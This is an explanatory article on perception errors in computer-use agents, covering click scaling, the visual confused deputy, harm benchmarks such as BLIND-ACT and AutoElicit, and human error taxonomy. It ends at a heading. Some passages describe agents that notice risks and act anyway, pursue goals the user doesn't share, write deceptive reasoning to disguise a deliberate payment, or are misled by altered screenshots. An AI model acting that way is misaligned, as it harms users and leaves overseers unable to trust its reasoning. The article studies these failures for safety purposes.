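# Misclicks and Visual Grounding Errors as a Source of Unintended Agent Actions

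## How a computer-use agent turns a screenshot into a click

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table or paying a bill, and the agent works through it by looking at screenshots and sending back clicks and keystrokes. This lets it use websites and programs that have no separate interface for machines, but it has to read the screen correctly. Even with a sensible plan, an agent can press the wrong button, misread a number or act on an outdated screenshot. These faults are commonly called perception errors, and any of them can lead to an unintended action, which is any action the user did not want, whatever the cause.

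Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice for $1,250.00, and the page has "Review details" and "Pay now" buttons side by side. *CONCLICK* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of where AI models click when they miss, uses a page like this to show how a misplaced click can start an unwanted payment.

In a misclick, the agent correctly decides to press "Review details" but clicks "Pay now" instead, which starts the payment. In a misreading, the agent opens the details, misreads the amount as $125.00 and tells the user that the bill is small. With a stale screenshot, the agent aims at the spot where "Review details" was a moment ago, but "Pay now" has since moved there.

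### One cycle, step by step

The agent's model works with the computer only through an ordinary program, which developers call a harness. The harness takes the screenshots and carries out the model's requests. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes this exchange as a loop. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* describe nearly the same loop for the GPT and Gemini models.

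The cycle begins when the harness captures the screen. Often it then shrinks the image, because models accept images only up to a certain size and larger ones cost more to process. Errors can already arise here, because small print blurs when the image shrinks and the screenshot can miss some elements entirely. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the area the screenshot covers. The model cannot see the menu, so it appears to fail at the task.

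Next, the model interprets the image to work out which application is open, what the text says and which elements will respond to a click. If it misreads the screen at this stage, its later actions may still follow logically from the mistaken belief. The model then plans a step based on the user's request and picks a target. Gemini models return a short statement of intent describing the step with every action. In a flight-booking example from Google, the intent is "Click the search box to type the destination", and the coordinates are 450 and 120.

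Getting from those words to those numbers is called grounding. The model has to find the place on the screen that corresponds to the element an instruction or plan refers to. Grounding is a separate skill from planning, and a model can be better at one than at the other. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was the stronger reasoner. The later Opus 4.7 roughly caught up with Sonnet 4.6 on clicking. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early computer-use agent, describes two kinds of training. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from worked examples, taught Operator to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, added reasoning and the ability to recover from errors.

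The model finally sends the harness a bare command such as click(450, 320). In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that this command has no meaning without the screenshot. The same coordinates might open a file on one screen and delete it on another, so a security rule that checks only the command can't distinguish the two actions.

The harness converts the coordinates into a position on the real screen and sends the click. Liu and colleagues estimate that models take from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds to respond, so the screen may have changed since the screenshot was taken. Some sample code from OpenAI checks the target's position again just before the click and stops if the target has moved.

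After the click, the harness takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. The new screenshot can help the model detect a mistake, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. Current tools also let a model request several actions in a row before it sees the screen again. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude clicks a text field, types "pictures of cats" and only then asks for a screenshot. If the click misses the field, the text goes into whatever the click selected instead.

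Anthropic tells developers to stop such a sequence as soon as one action fails. An action counts as failed only when the computer cannot carry it out, so this rule does not catch a click on the wrong button, which the harness reports as "OK".

### How a few pixels grow

When the harness shrinks a screenshot, it has to enlarge the model's coordinates again before it clicks. For the horizontal position the conversion is:

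position on screen = position in image × (screen width ÷ image width)

The vertical position is calculated the same way, using heights. Any error in the model's answer is multiplied by the same factor. On a 3840 × 2160 screen with a 1280 × 720 screenshot, the factor is 3, so a model that is 3 pixels off in the screenshot is 9 pixels off on the screen.

Whether that matters depends on the size of the target. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel-wide checkbox on such a screen, which shrinks to about 5 pixels in the smaller image. The checkbox's edge is 8 pixels from its centre on the real screen, so a click aimed at the centre misses if it is off by 9 pixels. The table shows the effect of the same 3-pixel sideways error on this checkbox at three image sizes: the default that Anthropic recommends for its Claude 4.6 models, the largest version of this screen that fits the limits of Opus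 4.7, and the full screen, which fits within the 10.24 million pixels that OpenAI allows.

| Image the model receives | Enlargement factor | Checkbox width in the image | Error on the real screen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 3.0 | 5.3 pixels | 9 pixels | Miss |
| 2576 × 1449 | 1.5 | 10.7 pixels | 4.5 pixels | Hit |
| 3840 × 2160 | 1.0 | 16 pixels | 3 pixels | Hit |

This comparison assumes that a model is equally precise, in image pixels, at every image size, which may well be false. Still, OpenAI reports that full-resolution screenshots improve click accuracy. But Anthropic observed significant losses of accuracy when screenshots exceeded its size limits and its servers shrank them automatically. Shrinking also brings neighbouring elements closer together. If 24 pixels separate "Review details" from "Pay now" on the real screen, only 8 separate them in the 1280 × 720 image.

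Gemini models give the position of every click on a 1000 × 1000 grid, whatever the screen's dimensions. The harness then converts that position to pixels. On the 1440 × 900 browser window in Google's sample code, the search-box click at (450, 120) becomes (648, 108). The grid also limits precision, since one horizontal step on a screen 3840 pixels wide is almost 4 pixels.

The conversion can also go wrong, in which case the error isn't the model's. If the harness doesn't scale up the coordinates in the 3840 × 2160 case, a click meant for the centre of the screen lands one sixth of the way across and down. Macs often produce the reverse problem, since their screenshots can have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that positions the mouse. Some position errors are easy to detect. In *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, Emile, a developer on OpenAI's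 forum, described receiving a click whose horizontal position was beyond the edge of the browser's visible area. A simple test for coordinates outside the screen would stop that click, but it would miss a misplaced click that stays on the screen and hits a button such as "Pay now".

The pattern of misses often indicates the cause. According to Anthropic, clicks that are always off in the same direction usually mean a scaling fault in the harness. Clicks that land just outside the target suggest a very small target, lost detail or a distorted image. When the model clicks a different element, the likely cause is an ambiguous instruction or a similar-looking element nearby, and correcting the scaling will not help.

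### Agents that see more than pixels

Software usually holds more information about its own screen than a screenshot shows. A web browser represents each page as a Document Object Model (DOM), which records the page's elements and how they are nested. Browsers and operating systems also maintain an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements made for assistive software such as screen readers. Cloudflare's accessibility tree endpoint returns this tree for a given web page, including each element's role (such as button, link or heading), name, value and state.

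Some agents receive this structure as text. Playwright, a tool for automating web browsers, gives every element in the tree a short reference. On the invoice page, the model might receive these two lines:

- button "Review details" [ref=e12]
- button "Pay now" [ref=e15]

To open the details, the model outputs a click on element e12, and the software locates that element. The model doesn't have to estimate a position from a screenshot, which avoids scaling errors and near misses. It can still choose the wrong element, particularly when several buttons on the page have the same name.

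Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a version of Claude's tools that works inside web pages, also recommends references over coordinates wherever the tree is usable, because references survive layout changes. If the page has changed so much that a reference no longer applies, Playwright returns an error and suggests looking at the page again, whereas a click at outdated coordinates produces no such error. With Anthropic's tool, this safeguard depends on the developer's harness, because Anthropic's servers cannot detect outdated references.

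However, according to Anthropic, the tree often contains nothing useful in places such as drawing surfaces, remote desktops and embedded content from other websites. Even an ordinary button can lack a label. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon with no accessible name, where the model has to take a screenshot and click at roughly (850, 45) instead. An agent that can use both the tree and screenshots may therefore switch between them within one task, judging positions visually where the tree is least informative.

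Agents that write code can also have this problem. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate interfaces by writing short programs instead of requesting individual clicks, and it suggests libraries including Playwright and PyAutoGUI. A program that controls a browser through Playwright can refer to elements directly, but one that moves the mouse with PyAutoGUI still takes its coordinates from a screenshot.

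### Scoring a click, and what a miss can cost

Each grounding test case includes a screenshot, an instruction and a marked region around the correct element. The usual measure of grounding is point accuracy, the share of the model's predicted clicks that fall inside these regions.

Zhang and colleagues' main complaint about this measure is that it treats all misses alike. On the invoice page, a click on the empty space beside the buttons probably does nothing, while a click on "Pay now" may transfer $1,250.00, yet both lower the score by the same amount. Across the five sets of test screens in their study, about 74% to 88% of wrong clicks hit another element rather than empty space.

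The harm from a misclick depends largely on whether it triggers a consequential action, meaning one whose effects are serious or hard to undo, such as paying, sending or deleting. When OpenAI wrote its rules for Operator, it sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. In its later guide for developers, OpenAI says an agent should get the user's approval immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a financial transaction or changes who has access to an account. OpenAI also counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, so the agent should ask before it types rather than waiting until it submits the form.

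Anthropic and Google also provide for a person to approve risky actions. But an agent that works from pixels alone issues the same kind of command for either button on the invoice page, a left click at a pair of coordinates. If it is aiming for "Review details", it has no reason to ask for permission, even if the click will land on the other button.

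## Telling a perception error from a bad decision

A user who finds that an agent has paid the $1,250.00 invoice can't tell from the payment alone what went wrong. The agent may have aimed at "Review details" and hit "Pay now", or it may have read the page correctly and decided to pay. These errors need different fixes, because more accurate clicking won't stop an agent that has decided to pay.

An action is a perception error if the agent would not have taken it had it seen the screen correctly. If the agent would have taken it anyway, the fault lies in its decision or its goals. Seeing the screen correctly includes knowing where each element is at the moment of the click, so this test covers misclicks and stale screenshots as well as misreadings. Liu and colleagues similarly describe an agent performing an operation "it would not authorize under accurate perception".

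### The visual confused deputy

Liu and colleagues call this failure a visual confused deputy and define it formally. The model receives a screenshot s′, which may differ from the real screen, and outputs an action a = f(s′), where f stands for the model. The coordinates in that action fall on some element of the real screen, e_actual, while the model meant to act on e_perceived. A visual confused deputy event occurs when:

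e_perceived ≠ e_actual

On the invoice page, e_perceived is "Review details" and e_actual is "Pay now". Liu and colleagues list three possible causes of this mismatch: the model makes a grounding error, the screen changes between the screenshot and the click, or an attacker alters the screenshot before the model receives it. If an attacker is responsible, the model may have interpreted the altered image perfectly. The definition doesn't require harm, so clicking a harmless neighbouring button also counts.

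The name comes from an older computer security problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The company also gave the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory, and when a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

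Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, but no way to specify which it was using for each file. His solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would write the user's output with the user's token, which would not grant access to the billing file.

A computer-use agent has a similar weakness. It often acts with the full authority of the user's accounts, and when it clicks at a pair of coordinates, it uses that authority on whatever is there. But Tymshare's compiler wrote to exactly the file it was given, and another party's request misdirected it. An ordinary misclick involves no such party, so Hardy's story fits altered screenshots better than it fits accidental errors.

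The formula also covers fewer errors than the counterfactual test. Suppose the user has told the agent to pay any invoice under $500. The agent misreads $1,250.00 as $125.00 and clicks "Pay now". There is no mismatch under the formula, because the agent clicked the button it meant to click. But it would not have paid if it had read the amount correctly.

### Four causes of an unintended action

Misperception is only one of the reasons an agent might pay the invoice against the user's wishes. The table compares it with three others.

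| Cause | What happens on the invoice page | Would a correct view of the screen have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The agent aims at "Review details" and hits "Pay now" | Yes |
| Poor reasoning from a correct view | The agent assumes that reviewing an invoice includes paying it | No |
| Disregard of a risk it has seen | The agent notes a warning that the invoice may be a duplicate, then pays anyway | No |
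| Pursuit of a goal the user doesn't share | The agent pays to keep a service running that it relies on, although the user wants to cancel it | No |

The counterfactual test identifies misperception but can't distinguish the other causes from each other. Distinguishing them requires evidence of how the agent reached its decision, usually the reasoning it writes before each action.

*OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for computer-use agents, includes a typical case of poor reasoning. An agent asked to delete only the YouTube entries from a browsing history deletes the whole history. It can find and press the right controls, but it has dropped a condition from the request.

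Most evidence on agents pursuing goals their users don't share comes from separate research on deception and self-preservation. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat such behaviour as a separate category, "agentic misalignment", and exclude it from their experiments. They consider harm from misunderstood instructions more immediate, given what current agents can do.

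### Harm from agents that can see the screen

Jones and colleagues study agents that misunderstand a request and then work towards a harmful result, even though neither the user nor anything on the screen is malicious. In their main example, the user wants an account with limited rights for remote login, but the agent turns on password login for the whole machine, which makes the machine easier to attack. They deliberately exclude misclicks. If an agent presses "Delete" instead of "Save" because of a grounding error, they classify that as a general mistake.

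The AutoElicit method starts from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate real desktop software. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the new wording still resembles a normal request and has a safe interpretation. The agent then attempts the task, and a model judges the outcome. If no harm occurs, AutoElicit rewords the instruction and tries again, up to ten times.

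The experiment started with 361 reworded instructions based on 66 tasks. The table gives the share of these instructions that eventually led to harm when GPT-5 reworded them further.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (sample of 120) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Even so, the results don't estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because AutoElicit searches for wording that leads them to do so. Between 69% and 86% of AutoElicit's successes needed further rewording after the first attempt.

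The automatic judge also overcounts harm. Jones and colleagues took the scenarios that had produced the worst harm with Haiku and reran them with Opus 4.5. The judge reported harm for 80% to 93% of the instructions, depending on the type of task and the rewording model, while human reviewers confirmed it for 57% to 80%. The confirmed cases are still good evidence that agents can do damage without misclicking. For instance, vague requests to clean up files led agents to delete too much. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven agents, each agent caused harm at least once in three attempts on 35% to 54% of them.

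Jones and colleagues rely on the agent's written reasoning to separate misunderstandings from misclicks. Operator doesn't output any reasoning, so the judge had to work from its actions and screenshots alone. Operator's figures may therefore include some misclicks.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, study a related problem that they call blind goal-directedness: agents pursue the user's goal even when the context makes it unsafe, unreasonable or impossible. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks divided equally among three patterns:

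- **Missing context:** The user asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- **Guessing:** The user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and the agent picks one by its name without reading it, which deletes all the files.
- **Contradictory or impossible goals:** The user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

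Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A language model judged whether each agent set out to do the undesired thing and whether it succeeded. On average, agents set out to do it in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. The judge's labels matched human labels 93.75% of the time, but this was checked on only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

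Poor vision probably explains little of this result. The agents received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots (DeepSeek-R1 received only the tree), so they didn't have to read everything from pixels. An added instruction to pause and reflect before each step also lowered the rate of undesired intentions from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4, and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. The instruction didn't make the images any clearer, although it may have led the models to examine the screen more carefully.

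BLIND-ACT also shows that weak execution can hide bad decisions. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, set out to do the undesired thing in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. Counting only the completed cases would make it look like the safest of the nine models.

### Sorting failures by what the agent wrote

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, try to measure how often each kind of fault occurs by sorting the failures of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They count a failure as a grounding error only if the model's written reasoning names the right target but its action misses it, as when a click lands just beside the intended menu item.

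If the reasoning names the wrong target, Choi and colleagues give the failure a different label. They use "visual state misunderstanding" when the model misreads the screen, such as by entering a formula in the "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned". They use "cognitive failure" when the model misunderstands the task or what to do next. "Hidden operation blindness" covers failures to find a command that isn't visible, such as one inside a menu.

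Grounding errors occurred in 27.5% of tasks on OSWorld and in 70.0% on WebForge, a benchmark of web tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the many small, tightly packed targets on web pages.

These are shares of all tasks, including successful ones, so the shares among failures are somewhat higher. On OSWorld, 82.6% of tasks were labelled as cognitive failures. Only tasks that failed at least partly could receive a label, so at least 82.6% failed, and grounding errors occurred in at most a third of those failures (27.5 ÷ 82.6). On WebForge, the model completed one of 50 tasks, and 35 of the 49 failures, or about 71%, involved a grounding error.

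A run can have more than one label, so the labels' shares can't be added together. In one run, the model correctly found the window for streaming a video, misclicked the "Play" button and then wrongly assumed that it had finished, so the run includes both a grounding error and a cognitive failure. A label therefore records that an error happened during the task, but that error may not be the only reason the task failed.

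The answer also depends on how broadly one defines perception. For misclicks alone, the relevant figure is 27.5%. But misreadings are perception errors too, and visual state misunderstandings occurred in 73.1% of OSWorld tasks, so perception errors of all kinds affected at least that share if the labels are right. The labels' accuracy is uncertain because a language model assigned them, and Choi and colleagues report no human check.

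An experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that "cognitive failure" and "grounding error" describe different problems. When they gave the model full screenshots from similar past tasks, cognitive failures on OSWorld fell from 82.6% to 75.0%, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. The extra images seem to have helped the model understand the task but made it harder to locate the target.

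Without such sorting, readers can easily mistake failed tasks for missed clicks. Liu and colleagues call grounding errors the dominant cause of visual confused deputy events. To support this, they cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that agents miss their target with 56.7% of their actions. But that is exactly the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 failed in one of the tests in *OSWorld-MCP*. The figure is therefore probably a task failure rate, and an agent can fail a task without missing any clicks.

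### Hard cases

Choi and colleagues' rule works only if the written reasoning reflects what led to the action. *PACT* (2026), a study of how to train agents to carry out their own plans, describes "execution gaps", in which a model writes a valid next step and then takes a different action. In one example, the stated step is a downward swipe, but the model outputs an upward finger motion. The rule would probably count this as a grounding error because the plan is right and the low-level action is wrong, but nothing in the example suggests that the model misjudged where anything was on the screen.

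An agent's written reasoning can also match a mistaken action. *PACT* warns that rewarding a model for consistency may lead it to adapt its plan to justify an incorrect action. An agent about to click "Pay now" by mistake might then write that payment is the sensible next step, and the rule would not record a grounding error. Conversely, a deliberate action can look like a misclick. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may be unfaithful or even deceptive, so an agent with a goal of its own could name "Review details" as its target and pay the invoice anyway.

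Experiments can provide evidence without assuming that the agent's stated reasoning is accurate. One of *PACT*'s tests keeps the plan fixed and has the model generate only the action, which isolates faults in execution. A similar test for perception would give the agent the correct text and positions of the elements and check whether it still takes the same action. If it does, poor vision is unlikely to be the cause.

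A misreading can also lead to a plan that is sound except for its premise. The agent that misreads $1,250.00 as $125.00 follows the user's instruction to pay invoices under $500, and its click is accurate. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, this would not be a grounding error, but the mistake fits their label for visual state misunderstanding, and the counterfactual test identifies it as a perception error. A reviewer would have to compare the amount with the screenshot to find the mistake, because the agent's reasoning alone would look correct.

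Misreading and careless reasoning can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent believes that it has already filtered a list of invoices, but the filter never took effect. It may have misread the screen, or it may have assumed that its earlier click worked and never checked. Either way, it would have acted differently if it had seen the screen correctly, so both count as perception errors under the counterfactual test. However, a sharper image would help only if the agent had misread the screen.

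Other agents notice a problem and go ahead anyway. In one BLIND-ACT run, o4-mini wrote that the file permissions the user had requested were insecure and recommended safer ones, then typed the command for the insecure ones. In another, the user asked for a 20,000 GB disk partition on a 54 GB disk. Claude Sonnet 4 called this unsafe and unrealistic but went ahead because the user had asked for it. Both models had clearly recognized the problem, so these were bad decisions.

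The death threat task is harder to classify. GPT-4.1 quoted the threat in its reasoning and then discussed only where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use. It had read the words correctly, so better vision would not have helped, but it never identified them as a reason to stop. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a warning, a reviewer often can't tell whether the agent missed the warning or ignored it.

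An agent may acknowledge a warning and still misclick. Liu and colleagues tested their proposed guardrail on a scenario where an agent means to press "Cancel" in a software updater but hits "Install Now". If the agent had just noted a warning about the update, the click would look like deliberate disregard. A reviewer would have to compare the button the agent named with the one it hit to find the cause.

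### Is a harmful mistake "misalignment"?

OpenAI doesn't separate perception errors from bad decisions in its safety report on Operator. It sorts risks by who might be "misaligned": a user who asks for something harmful, an adversarial website, or a model that "makes a harmful mistake". The mistakes it describes range from a typo in a sent email to a large transfer to the wrong party. An action counts as a harmful mistake if it departs from the user's intent and causes harm, whether the model misread the screen, misclicked or made a poor decision.

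There are good reasons to group these errors together. The user loses the same $1,250.00 in every case, and the cause is often unknown. OpenAI gives the example of an email sent to the wrong recipient but doesn't explain whether the model misread an address or chose the wrong person. Since Operator doesn't output its reasoning, outside researchers would struggle to find out. Calling such errors misalignment also makes them harder to dismiss as ordinary software faults.

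OpenAI relies mainly on confirmation prompts to reduce harm from mistakes, but these work better against some causes of error than others. A prompt gives the user a chance to catch an error whatever its cause, but the agent won't ask for confirmation if it fails to detect that it is making a payment.

Jones and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a failure of alignment involves coordinated effort towards a harmful outcome that the user didn't want. They exclude general mistakes because they expect these to become rarer as agents grow more capable, and they want safety research to focus on problems that capability alone won't solve. If misclicks counted as misalignment, a model could appear better aligned just because it had learned to click more accurately.

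Researchers can also take misclicks seriously without calling them misalignment. Liu and colleagues argue that perception failures are a security problem, but they use "intent alignment" for a different case, in which an agent correctly carries out a user's harmful request.

OpenAI's use of "misaligned" is easier to defend for an action than for a model. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI defines a mistake as an action "misaligned with the user's intent". That fits an accidental payment, which the user didn't want. But calling the model misaligned suggests that something is wrong with its goals, and a misclick isn't evidence of that.

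## Slips, lapses and mistakes: what research on human error offers

Psychologists were classifying human errors, such as pressing the wrong button by accident, long before computer-use agents existed. Much of their vocabulary comes from Donald Norman of the University of California, San Diego, who published a theory of slips in 1981, and James Reason of the University of Manchester, who set out a broader scheme in his book *Human Error* (1990). Their work is useful for agents because different classes of error call for different remedies.

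### How people go wrong

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including one in which someone threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. He explains slips through schemas, the learned routines people use to carry out practised tasks. A driver on the way home intends only to get home, and schemas take care of the steering and braking. Many schemas are active at once, and an active schema runs when the situation roughly matches its triggering conditions.

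A slip can therefore begin at several points. The person may misjudge the situation or specify the intention too loosely. A strong habit may take over, or the right schema may fade before it is needed. An active schema may also run at the wrong moment. Norman gives the example of going to the fish shop, which requires turning off his usual road home. If the schema for the turn-off isn't active enough at the junction, he follows his usual route home instead of going to the shop.

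Reason's scheme includes errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems, which Norman leaves out. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his later book *The Human Contribution*, Reason asks whether the person's actions went as planned and, if they did, whether the plan achieved its aim. A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly, as when a doctor writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A lapse is a failure of memory, and Reason's example is a nurse who gives a dose late. A mistake is a wrong intention carried out correctly, as when a doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems.

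Some mistakes, which Reason calls rule-based, come from misapplying a familiar rule. During a flu epidemic, for instance, a doctor may fail to see that a child with a fever has meningitis. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in new situations, where the person has no ready-made rule and has to improvise.

Reason's 1990 definition of error, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error*, excludes failures due to chance. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes his example of a pedestrian hit by falling space debris while crossing the street, who fails to get across but has made no error. Good luck doesn't count as correct performance either, as when a badly hit golf ball bounces off a tree and onto the green.

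Both cases have counterparts on a screen. A click that misses "Review details" but happens to hit another link to the same page is still a slip. Developers can plan for a pop-up that appears under the pointer just before a click because pop-ups, unlike falling space debris, are common, even if the agent may seem as unlucky as the pedestrian.

### The same classes in an agent

Norman and Reason wrote about people, so applying their classes to agents is an analogy. The table gives an example of each class on the invoice site. It includes violations, which Reason keeps separate from errors.

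| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The intention is right but the execution is wrong | The agent aims at "Review details" and clicks the neighbouring "Pay now" |
| Lapse | Memory fails | The agent forgets that it has already submitted the payment form and submits it again |
| Mistake | The intention is wrong but the execution is right | The agent falsely believes that a personal account belongs to the user's business and pays from it |
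| Violation | The agent knowingly breaks a rule | The user has told the agent to ask before every payment, and it pays without asking |

The same action can be a slip or a mistake, depending on what the person intended. Johnson's interface design textbook *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives the example of someone who replies to everyone on a company email. This was a mistake if the person chose "Reply All" and later regretted it, but a slip if they were aiming for the "Reply" button next to it. Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents in their rule for labelling grounding errors.

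Lapses are harder to distinguish from slips. Norman cites a person who started to pour a second kettle of water into a full teapot, with no memory of having just made the tea. He treats repeated steps as slips, whereas Reason lists forgetting one's previous actions as a failure of memory. An agent that submits a form twice may no longer have a record of the first submission, or it may have the record and fail to use it.

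Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, describes errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive similarly treats errors as unintentional and violations as deliberate, according to *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of accidents in South Korea. Whether a model has motives is debatable, but a reviewer can check whether it mentioned a rule before breaking it. If it never did, the reviewer may be unable to tell a violation from a lapse.

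### Active errors and latent conditions

Reason also distinguishes errors by when they take effect. In *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of the 1990 book, he describes active errors, which have almost immediate effects, and latent errors, which can lie dormant until they combine with other factors. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a medical journal article with the same title as the book, uses the term "latent conditions" instead. These result from decisions by designers, managers and people who write procedures, which may have been reasonable at the time.

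The article also presents his "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice is behind it. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

PSNet's *Systems Approach* (2019), a guide from a US government patient safety website, applies these ideas to an operation on a woman's left hand. The surgeon was supposed to release a trigger finger but performed a carpal tunnel release. PSNet classifies this as a slip because other patients' needs had distracted the surgeon. Several latent conditions also contributed. Delays had put the staff under pressure and changed the team, and the lack of an interpreter led the team to skip its formal check before the operation. The computer monitors were placed so that nurses had to turn away from the patient.

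On the invoice page, the accidental click on "Pay now" is the active error. The latent conditions might include a web designer's decision to put the buttons side by side, an agent developer's decision to shrink the screenshots, and a payment service that offers no time to cancel. These conditions exist before the click, so someone could find and change them before an unwanted payment occurs. In a commentary on computer failures, Norman argues that punishing the operator leaves the error-prone situation in place. Calling the payment a "model error" and investigating no further could also leave these conditions unchanged.

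In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that human error isn't a well-defined category. In their view, people attribute error to a person or team through a social and psychological process, and knowing the outcome can bias it. A reviewer who knows that an agent paid the wrong invoice may likewise judge its last click more careless than an identical click that did no harm.

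### Where a misreading belongs

The error of the agent that misreads $1,250.00 as $125.00, and so pays an invoice above the user's $500 limit, is harder to classify because the answer depends on which of the agent's intentions one considers. Its intention to pay that invoice was wrong, so the error looks like a mistake. But its broader intention, to pay only invoices within the limit, was right, and the fault arose when it read the screen.

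Researchers have classified similar human errors in different ways. Norman counts misjudging a situation as a slip. His main example is the mode error, in which someone types text while an editor is waiting for commands. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript. Norman argues that the person's intention and typing are both correct, but that the person has misunderstood the situation. A click based on a stale screenshot fits this description well, because it would have been correct on the screen the agent saw.

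Reason also puts misidentification under slips and lapses. He notes that train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that point. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital*, a study based on nurses' accounts, also counts misinterpreted information among slips and lapses. But *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* uses a scheme that lists perceptual errors separately from skill-based errors and decision errors.

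Johnson's definitions allow either answer. He lists "attention slips", such as booking a hotel without noticing that the price is per person, but he also says that mistakes can come from inaccurate or incomplete information. His account of a false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows how hard it can be to tell slips from mistakes. An investigation found that the employee responsible for the alert didn't realize officials had planned a drill. He deliberately clicked the button for a real alert and then clicked "Yes" on the confirmation screen. Johnson calls this a slip from the officials' point of view and a mistake from the employee's.

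For agents, treating misreadings as a separate class is probably the most practical choice. The counterfactual test groups them with misclicks, but moving "Pay now" further from "Review details" does not help an agent that misreads the amount and intends to pay. That agent needs a clearer image or the amount as text, which is closer to the usual remedy for a mistake.

### Matching remedies to errors

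PSNet argues that slips call for changes to equipment, procedures and surroundings, while mistakes usually call for more training or supervision. It says that health care has too often responded to slips as if they were mistakes, even though slips are far more common. The nurses' accounts show a similar pattern, with 16 errors involving slips or lapses and only five involving mistakes.

Slips may not dominate in agents, even though they do in people. In Choi and colleagues' study, cognitive failures were far more common than grounding errors on OSWorld, although benchmark runs aren't directly comparable with hospital reports.

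To prevent misplaced clicks, Johnson recommends large targets with space between them. This should also help agents that work from pixels, but an agent's developer usually doesn't control the websites the agent visits. The developer can at least avoid shrinking the screenshot.

Undo limits the harm from a slip only if someone notices the slip, which can be difficult. Norman describes a driver who wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror but kept asking him to adjust the window. The driver apparently monitored whether he was pronouncing the word properly and didn't notice that it was the wrong word. Norman concludes that people need feedback at several levels, from the movement to its purpose. A harness that reports "OK" after a click gives feedback only at a low level. Checking whether the click achieved its purpose requires another look at the screen.

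Forced pauses, such as confirmation dialogs, can also catch slips. If an agent clicks "Pay now" by accident and the site shows "Pay $1,250.00?", the new screenshot conflicts with the agent's plan to review the details, which gives it a reason to cancel. An agent that meant to pay sees no conflict and will probably confirm, as the employee in Hawaii did. A pause is therefore a weaker defence against mistakes, unless it brings in new information or a person with a different view of the situation.

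Johnson warns that users who are asked to confirm their actions soon do so automatically, because most of those actions are fine. He suggests making "Cancel" the default choice so that confirming takes an extra step. Users who have to approve an agent's actions many times a day could also start approving them automatically.

For lapses, Johnson recommends memory aids and a clear display of progress. An agent's harness could keep a list of submitted forms and show it to the model before each new submission. It could also block a second payment of the same invoice, which would work even if the model ignored the list.

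Johnson recommends preventing mistakes by giving people accurate information in a form they can easily understand. An agent that confuses two accounts might need to see each account's full name and owner, and a larger button would not help. However, *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* found that some errors fitted more than one of Reason's classes, so a single incident may justify several remedies.

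### Where the analogy fails

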